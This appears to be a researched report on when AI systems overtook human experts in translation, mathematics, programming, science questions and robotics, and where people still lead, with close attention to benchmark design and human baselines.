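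A sentence can have many good translations, so researchers ask bilingual judges to score a translation instead of counting its errors against a single answer. In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its program had reached human parity at translating news from Chinese to English. The judges saw one sentence at a time, and their scores for the program and for professional translators did not differ significantly.

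Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators as judges. The judges had no significant preference on accuracy between the two versions when they saw single sentences, but they preferred the human one when they saw whole articles. Many errors are visible only when sentences are read together. For example, a program that translates each sentence separately may give a company two different names in one article, or turn "she" into "he" halfway through.

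Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more predictable than original writing, which makes it easier to translate back. The human translations were better than the AI's on sentences originally written in Chinese.

Five years later, people had clearly lost their lead on this pair of languages in at least one test. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compiled results from the field's main contest, the annual evaluation of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In these tests, trained judges marked every error and its severity. The human translation from Chinese to English ranked 12th of 16 in 2023. The judges found errors in 87% of its passages, but this alone doesn't mean that the translator was careless, because a human translation from English to Chinese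 ranked first in 2022 with errors in 86% of its passages.

Kim and colleagues found that a human translation came first in five of the six language pairs they examined from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024.

### The 2025 evaluation

The claim in *REBEAL*'s title that human translations "are no longer the best" is too strong, because the next year's evaluation covered more languages and gave a mixed result. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes human evaluations for 16 language pairs, 15 of which included a professional translation. The judges saw passages of about 100 words in the context of longer documents. For most pairs, they marked the errors and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. The table shows nine of the pairs.

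| Translation | Human | Best program | Program's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | +0.2 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | +4.2 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | +6.3 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | +7.9 |
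| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | +12.9 |

The human translation was in the top group, either alone or tied with programs, for six of the 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16. The amount of text available in a language explains only part of the pattern. People won in Icelandic and Estonian, which have few speakers, but also in Japanese, which has plenty of text to learn from. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, programs often answered in Swahili instead. The Maasai scores mean very little, because the judges rarely agreed and rated even the human version as nearly worthless.

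A program that translates well into one language can do badly in another. Nine of the 18 programs scored below 5 out of 100 for Egyptian Arabic, and Kocmi and colleagues note that programs tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead. One of the nine, Algharb, had the highest score of all for English to Chinese.

Some features of the evaluation favored people. The organizers chose many passages they expected to be hard for programs, and for speech they gave the programs video clips with automatic transcripts that contained recognition errors. Other features worked against people. The translators were professionals, but their work didn't go through the repeated revision that a published book or a legal document gets. A single judge scored all the Czech to German translations, so that judge's taste could explain some of the gap. Literary texts got the highest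 scores of any type, perhaps because a judge looking for errors has no way to mark a translation as flat or dull.

### What slower judges notice

Judges in the 2024 contest spent a median of 34 seconds on each program's version of a passage. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional linguists judge a sample of the same English-to-Russian translations without time pressure. The linguists spent 6.3 minutes on each version and found 4.66 errors per passage, compared with 0.65 in the original evaluation.

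In the original evaluation, the human translation had the fewest errors, weighted by severity, but judges with extra time ranked it third, behind programs from the company Dubformer and from Anthropic. When the same judges rated each version for accuracy and fluency, the human translation averaged 83.9 out of 100, level with Dubformer's. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best programs may have passed human translators in accuracy while still writing less natural Russian. Most of the researchers work for Yandex, whose program was among those tested, but they don't appear to have tilted the test in its favor, since it came fifth of eight in the ratings.

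More careful judging put humans back ahead in 2018, but here it showed that the machine was more accurate, which quick judges had missed. The programs' remaining weaknesses had shifted from meaning to style, at least in this language pair.

### People who correct machine translations

The 2024 test set has become too easy for comparing the best programs. The AI company Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) calls an expanded version of it mostly "solved" by the top programs and finds the 2026 test much harder. For most of the contest's history, people translated the model answers, called reference translations, from scratch. WMT (2026) states that any reference translations for 2026 will be machine translations that people have corrected or that software has selected and reviewed.

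An automatic ranking of the 2026 entries suggests why. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), from the same team as *REBEAL*, used a program to score every entry. Machine translations corrected by people had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3. Automatic judges can be badly wrong. In 2025 they ranked the translation program Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human judges ranked it much lower, possibly because its developers had trained it to score well with similar automatic judges. The FACET program may likewise just give higher scores to polished text. If human judges agree with its ranking, translation in 2026 resembles chess in the years before 2017, when a person working with a program could still beat the program alone.

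## When did AI pass experts in mathematics, programming and science?

AI models overtook doctoral-level experts on a well-known set of science questions in late 2024. In 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved more problems than any student team at the world finals of the university programming contest. In 2026 they settled conjectures that mathematicians had studied for decades. The contests provide good human baselines, but harder tests often have none because few people could attempt every question.

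### From silver to a perfect score at the Olympiad

Contestants at the Olympiad are under 20 and have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. They must write full proofs, so a lucky guess earns few points.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's programs AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Margondai and colleagues point out that experts first had to rewrite the problems in a formal language. The programs then took two to three days to solve four of them, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

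A year later Google's Gemini Deep Think worked from the problems' original wording, kept to the contestants' time limit and scored 35 points. Dawn (2025) reported that the Olympiad's president confirmed the score. OpenAI's model also scored 35, but OpenAI had not officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The gold-medal cutoff that year was 35. About 10% of contestants won gold and five had perfect scores, so the best people were still ahead. Epoch AI learned little from the result, because Deep Think had already solved problems of similar difficulty from the US national olympiad.

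Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the Chinese company's dots-note-3.0 scored all 42 points at the Olympiad in July 2026. Huawei announced a perfect score for its own system the same week. Only seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. By RedNote's account, the companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, submitted solutions within a time limit and without human help, and had them graded by the organizers. The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other models and reported unofficial scores of 42 for each. The test can't rank people and models that all get full marks.

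### The hardest tier of FrontierMath

Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark to be much harder than a school contest. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems with known answers.

| Date | Model | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

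The two middle scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the last from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI replaced the original 48 problems in June 2026 with a revised set of 43, two of them public. The last score, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, is therefore not strictly comparable with the others.

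OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems, but the scores show no sign that this gave its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch AI had held back. The difference isn't statistically significant, but an unfair advantage would have pushed it the other way.

Nobody has measured how well people do on Tier 4. The nearest comparison is a 2025 competition on easier FrontierMath problems. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* uses it as a human baseline. About 40 outstanding undergraduates and subject specialists worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. Together, the teams solved 35% of the problems. Four and a half hours is very little time for research-level mathematics, and a specialist with several weeks might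 solve any one problem in their own field. But the problems cover so many fields that probably no mathematician could match GPT-6 Astra on the whole set.

### Problems that nobody had solved

For an open problem, the human baseline is years of failed attempts by mathematicians. After the 2025 Olympiad, the mathematician Junehyuk Jung suggested that AI might be less than a year away from helping to solve such problems, according to the South China Morning Post. Ten months later, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI describes this as the first time AI has autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics.

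In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which had resisted mathematicians since 1939. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of these rules can be reversed near every point, which means that inputs close to each other always give different outputs. According to the conjecture, any such rule can be reversed completely, so that no two inputs anywhere give the same output. The counterexample, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* prints in full, turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

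(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

A standard calculation shows that this rule is reversible near every point, yet it turns both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) into (0, 2, 0). The formula was very hard to find but is easy to check by hand, so mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*.

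Other results took far more computing power. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it at a cost of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been doing closely related research with Alpöge, questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from them. Such disputes make it harder to tell how much of a result is the AI's own.

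On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Open No More*), which implies it was given more than 3,700. No group of mathematicians has worked through the same list, so there is no human success rate for comparison. But the people who know these problems best had failed to solve the 372, in some cases for decades.

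People and AI have sometimes taken turns improving the same result. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped reduce it to 186. Progress was even faster on multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, and by August 2026 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. OpenAI's models lowered it to 2.25 in October and proved in November that it can't go any lower. Gasarch had expected either a further improvement or a long pause. "It never occurred to me that 2.25 would be proven optimal," he writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026).

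### How waves focus

When circular ripples run inward, they meet at the center in a brief spike much taller than the ripples themselves. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed that waves in general can't stay sharply focused for long, so their peaks are far lower at a typical moment than in the worst case. His proposal, the local smoothing conjecture, specifies how much lower they must be.

Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension on October 18, 2026, and the key was a new auxiliary equation it constructed, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. Wang and Joshua Zahl had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025.

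### How hard is it to satisfy every condition?

Suppose a host has a list of possible guests and many conditions that each involve three people, such as "invite Ann, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl". 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of guests meets all the conditions. With n possible guests there are 2ⁿ choices, so 30 possible guests give about a billion.

Some methods are faster than trying every choice. But in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that with n guests, the running time of any method must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), where c is some fixed number above zero. If c were 0.1, every ten extra guests would at least double the work. Hundreds of papers used this conjecture, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to argue that other problems are hard too.

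OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. As the guest list gets longer, it takes more and more extra guests to double the work, so no fixed c is small enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) explains that the earlier papers' conclusions have lost their support but may still be true. The new algorithm doesn't speed up some other famous problems, such as finding a traveling salesman's shortest route, and the larger P versus NP question remains open.

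The algorithm also has no practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. The model corrected experts' beliefs about what is possible in principle, but it did not write a program that is faster in practice.

### What computer checking adds

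A mathematician who referees a long proof may need months and can still miss a gap. Lean is a language for writing proofs in which a small program checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results. OpenAI had a Lean version of the local smoothing proof one day after its model found the proof. Without such checks, a few hundred manuscripts arriving at once would have overwhelmed the people able to judge them.

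Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the one people care about. A mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean could lead to a valid proof of something else, so people still have to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof. Szeider read the Lean statement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

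A checked proof may also not help experts understand why a result is true. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one of the manuscripts spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces the crucial idea without comment, deep in the paper, and writes that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organize groups to study them. AI has therefore surpassed mathematicians at settling many particular questions, but the evidence that it explains the answers as well as they do is much weaker.

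### Programming contests and longer tasks

Programming contests are a good test because a computer can run and score each entry. AI programs reached the top of several within a few months.

| Date | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AtCoder World Tour Finals, heuristic division | OpenAI's model came second to Przemysław Dębiak |
| August 2025 | International Olympiad in Informatics | OpenAI's system scored enough for sixth place among 330 students |
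| September 2025 | International Collegiate Programming Contest, world finals | OpenAI's models solved 12 of 12 problems, the best human team 11 and Google's Gemini 10 |
| December 2025 | AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | Sakana AI's agent came first |

At the collegiate finals, teams of three students share one computer for five hours. The companies could run many attempts in parallel, so the contest compares the quality of the solutions but not the resources used to find them. AtCoder's heuristic contests set problems for which nobody knows the best possible answer, and entrants keep improving their programs until time runs out. The July final lasted ten hours, and its human entrants were among the world's best at this kind of programming. Dębiak's win suggests the best person still had a small lead in the summer of 2025.

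In 2024, human experts could still overtake AI on machine-learning research tasks when both had more time. Margondai and colleagues cite results from RE-Bench, a set of such tasks. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the work takes skilled humans. Margondai and colleagues cite METR's finding that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, mainly on software and research-engineering tasks. Employers would expect a much higher success rate from a professional. According to one analysis of METR's data, tasks must be about four times shorter for a model to succeed 80% of the time. People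 also still outperform models on longer research projects.

Most coding benchmarks are less useful than these results for comparing AI with experts. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 74.1% on DeepSWE, but gives no human scores for either, so they don't show whether a good engineer would do better.

### Graduate-level science questions

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written for people with doctoral training. When it appeared in 2023, experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognized. The best model scored 39%.

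Most comparisons now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. The Policy Lab's list of human baselines gives two expert scores for it, 81.2% from the benchmark's own experts and 69.7% from people with doctorates whom OpenAI recruited. The first figure is probably too high, because the benchmark's creators favored questions that their experts had answered correctly. They also favored questions that people from other fields had got wrong, which helps explain why those people scored only 21.9%, less than the 25% expected from guessing.

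OpenAI's o1 model scored about 77% in September 2024, and its successor o3 scored 87.7% that December. Progress was so fast that the choice of expert baseline changes the date AI passed experts by only three months, compared with years on ImageNet. GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.0%.

Doing research takes much more than answering multiple-choice questions. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on two other science tests, 60.3% on LifeSciBench and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro. OpenAI gives no human scores for either test, so it isn't clear whether specialists would do better.

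### Proteins and hurricanes

Some of AI's clearest successes in science came from specialized programs. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a contest held every two years, research groups try to predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published.

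DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 protein-structure prediction contest with a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100. Researchers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. Its typical error was about the width of an atom, roughly a third of the next-best method's. No one can predict a protein's shape unaided, so the fairest human baseline is the other expert teams, who used their own programs. AlphaFold met the hardest standard by beating experts who had their tools. Predictions were scored against laboratory measurements, so the contest couldn't show that AlphaFold was better than an experiment.

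Hurricane forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because staff at the US National Hurricane Center publish an official forecast, which they prepare with the help of many computer models. In the 2025 Atlantic season, a new DeepMind model predicted storms' paths more accurately, on average, than the official forecasts.

The center's forecasters could consult the DeepMind model, so people with the model predicted storm tracks less accurately than the model alone. A single season has few storms, so the size of the lead could change. Forecasters also do work beyond predicting tracks, such as deciding which stretches of coast to warn.

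### One model in many fields

Deep Blue could play only chess, and even AlphaZero needed a separately trained copy for each game. The 2024 Olympiad programs were also specialized, and one was devoted to geometry. The models that reached gold in 2025 were general-purpose language models, although Google had given its model extra training on mathematical problems. OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture came from a general-purpose model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics.

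GPT-6 Astra best illustrates the change. It solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, beat the expert scores on GPQA, helped improve the record on prime gaps and found two previously unknown software flaws during a security test. Probably no human expert could do all of this. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists results in fields as far apart as group theory, lattice cryptography and quantum complexity. A mathematician would normally need years of training to contribute to even one of these fields.

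Specialized programs still produce the results on protein structure and hurricane tracks, where the input is a molecular sequence or the state of the atmosphere. General models have beaten experts mostly on problems that people can state in text and whose answers they can check.

Separate teams built the chess and backgammon programs that beat people in the 1990s, so each win was a fairly independent piece of evidence. If one model passes experts in mathematics, programming and science questions within two years, the three results may have the same cause, such as a better training method. They would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and the order in which they appeared may depend largely on which tests researchers happened to run first.

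## Where do people still do better?

People are still better than AI at housework and at research tasks that require judgment. In early 2025 they also had a large lead at solving unfamiliar puzzles, but they lost it on the best-known test within a year. Machines are already ahead in a few physical skills, such as drone racing. Robots are improving so quickly that results from spring 2026 were out of date by winter.

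### Household tasks

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts robots' success rate at 12% for "real household tasks", compared with 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated tasks. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the 12% to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark built around 1,000 household activities, on which the top team fully completed 12.4% of tasks in simulation, not in people's homes.

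Task length probably explains much of the difference between the two scores. A typical RLBench task is one short action, such as opening a drawer, while a BEHAVIOR-1K activity requires many actions in sequence. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row only 12% of the time.

Margondai and colleagues assumed a human level of 100% on these tasks because people do such chores routinely. That is reasonable for loading a dishwasher, but it doesn't cover speed or breakages, which would matter to anyone choosing between a robot and a cleaner.

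Until recently, the best robot controllers were specialized programs that learned from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and a network learns to imitate the movements. The person's success also shows that the robot's body can do the task, so failures must come mostly from the controller. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of everyday challenges admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but one company's robots did both with vision alone.

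In September 2026 general-purpose language models became serious competitors in robotics. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with very good results after five attempts. Such a model looks at camera images and writes code that moves the robot. Its success depends a great deal on how it controls the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained separately to move the robot.

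*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested language models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

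The average combines very different results across tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting parts onto a moving cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none of them ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

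AI's results are less favorable on real robots than in simulation. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with two-armed robots and repeats each task 30 times. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) gives the best language model's result on the hardest tasks of another real-robot benchmark, RoboDojo-RC. The following table compares these results with the simulated ones.

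| Test | Setting | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RLBench, short actions | Simulation | 89.4% |
| Artificial Analysis' ten tasks | Simulation | 61% |
| XDOF's 16 two-armed tasks | Real robots | 41.2% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, long household activities | Simulation | 12.4% |
| RoboDojo-RC, hardest tasks | Real robots | About 10% |

The first and fourth rows are from the AI Index and predate the September models, so they probably understate what robots can do now. XDOF's score had been 19.6% two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to tie a knot or spread out a T-shirt in this test. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt.

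Playground combines many benchmarks into a single rating and uses it to calculate the odds that one robot controller will outscore another. The best controller's odds against a fixed rival from 2024 doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September. The recent rate is based on less than three months of data, and two models released eight days apart account for most of the jump. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, projects that the best model will finish nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks within a year if the recent pace holds, but only about a quarter at the older pace. That range is too wide for the projections to be of much use for planning.

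Robots are also slow and expensive. On that benchmark, the top language model takes about 30 minutes and $115 in computing charges for each task it completes. At that price, few people would pay a robot to do housework, even if it never failed.

### Physical skills that machines have learned

Robots do much better when they repeat the same movements. Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. One failure in 25 would still be costly on a busy line. The result was a proof of concept in a working factory, where the parts and their positions vary far less than the contents of a kitchen.

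In drone racing, pilots wearing video goggles fly small drones through a series of gates. In 2022 a drone called Swift, from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It had trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator and used only its own camera and motion sensors. The course was indoors and Swift had trained for that exact layout, so the races showed superhuman speed under narrow conditions. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a tournament in Abu Dhabi against opponents who included former world champions.

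Table tennis demands similar speed, but players must also keep adapting to an opponent. Google DeepMind's robot played 29 people in 2024. It beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players, but lost to all the advanced ones. That made it a good amateur, though the result predates the recent progress in robot control.

There is far more data on driving. By January 2025, Waymo's taxis had covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's researchers compared the taxis' crashes with estimates for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Serious crashes are rare, so the 85% figure is much less certain.

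The human baseline in Waymo's comparison is everyone on the road, including drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The data are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver where they operate. They don't show that the cars are as safe as a sober professional with 20 years of experience, which expert parity would require. They also don't cover snowy roads or cities that Waymo hasn't mapped.

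Surgery is at a much earlier stage. Surgeons steer most of the surgical robots in hospitals. In 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out a key stage of gallbladder removal without help on eight organs from dead pigs. It succeeded every time but took longer than an expert surgeon. With only eight attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 30%, and an organ on a bench doesn't bleed or move as the patient breathes. Surgeons still have a large lead, but no trial on living patients has measured its size.

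### Learning something new

A person can pick up an unfamiliar game in minutes. In 2015 DeepMind's program for Atari video games needed about 38 days' worth of play to learn each game, while the professional tester who provided the human baseline had practiced for about two hours. By 2021 the program EfficientZero needed only two hours of play to reach 109% of the tester's level on the median game in a set of 26. It did this by learning to predict what would happen next and using those predictions to plan.

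After two hours of play, the program EfficientZero can match a person at many simple Atari games, even though it started without the human tester's knowledge of what balls, ladders and enemies are. But Atari games are short and simple by modern standards, and the program had to learn each one separately.

The ARC-AGI puzzles test how well a solver handles problems that are almost entirely new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Because every puzzle has its own rule, memorizing old puzzles doesn't help much. Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. They also report that leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test appeared in 2025.

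Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on this test in February 2026, less than a year after it came out. That is well above an ordinary person's success rate, so ordinary people had already lost this advantage when Margondai and colleagues called it one of the more durable human ones. At least some people can solve essentially every puzzle, so the best human solvers may still be level or ahead.

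A third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the static puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal by trying things. Leading models scored below 1% when it launched in March 2026. Given the history of ARC-AGI-2, that score may not reflect the current gap, because much stronger models came out in the autumn.

People have a clearer advantage in how little experience they need. Children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to Margondai and colleagues, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Models also don't normally change their parameters while in use. Training a model on new material alone can overwrite what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The models in the humanoid test therefore had to write notes for themselves. Notes can store a fact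 or a useful piece of code, but they may be a poor substitute for the skill a person builds by practicing a movement.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

A person can work on a project for months. To compare AI with people on longer work, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take to do the work. When a model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than they do.

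METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their success rates. One way to write such a curve is

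probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 6.8 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. An employer who needs work to be right nearly every time should therefore expect much less from these models than "27 hours" suggests.

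How long a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues estimate that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as the long-run average up to 2025. Two outside checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual values:

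- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that defeats some professionals is harder than the successful times imply.
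- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes turned out to be about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Fithian's result implies that some of the early growth in time horizons was easier to achieve than it looked. This doesn't apply to the recent growth, which has all been in the range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

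### The RE-Bench comparison two years later

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, has seven tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a training program run faster. Scores depend on how much a person or AI agent improves a starting solution, so extra time can always help. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored far higher than human experts, but the experts were slightly ahead with eight hours and far ahead with 32.

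METR estimated the 32-hour result by taking the best of several experts' separate eight-hour attempts. The comparison measured whether four experts working separately would produce a better solution than an agent with many tries. The result is often taken as evidence that people are better at sustained work, but no expert had more than eight hours on a task.

The result is now mostly of historical interest, because Kinniment and colleagues found that current models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimization tasks. A pilot study also suggests that models are improving quickly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what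 the others achieved in eight. The study used one task and measured people and models working together, so it can't show how much the people were still contributing.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, which makes them fair to both people and AI but unlike most jobs. An employee's task usually depends on earlier conversations, a large body of existing code and knowledge of what colleagues want. OpenAI has measured how well its agents do this kind of work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

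A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published success rates in November. In October the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that 25% success rate as a 75% failure rate on core engineering work.

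A success rate of 46% on these tasks implies a time horizon of a little under three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that the horizons at 80% success that forecasters extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, because the forecasters estimated the horizons from models' scores on other benchmarks. But even the tenfold gap is large, and Naam is right that readers shouldn't treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a model can take over.

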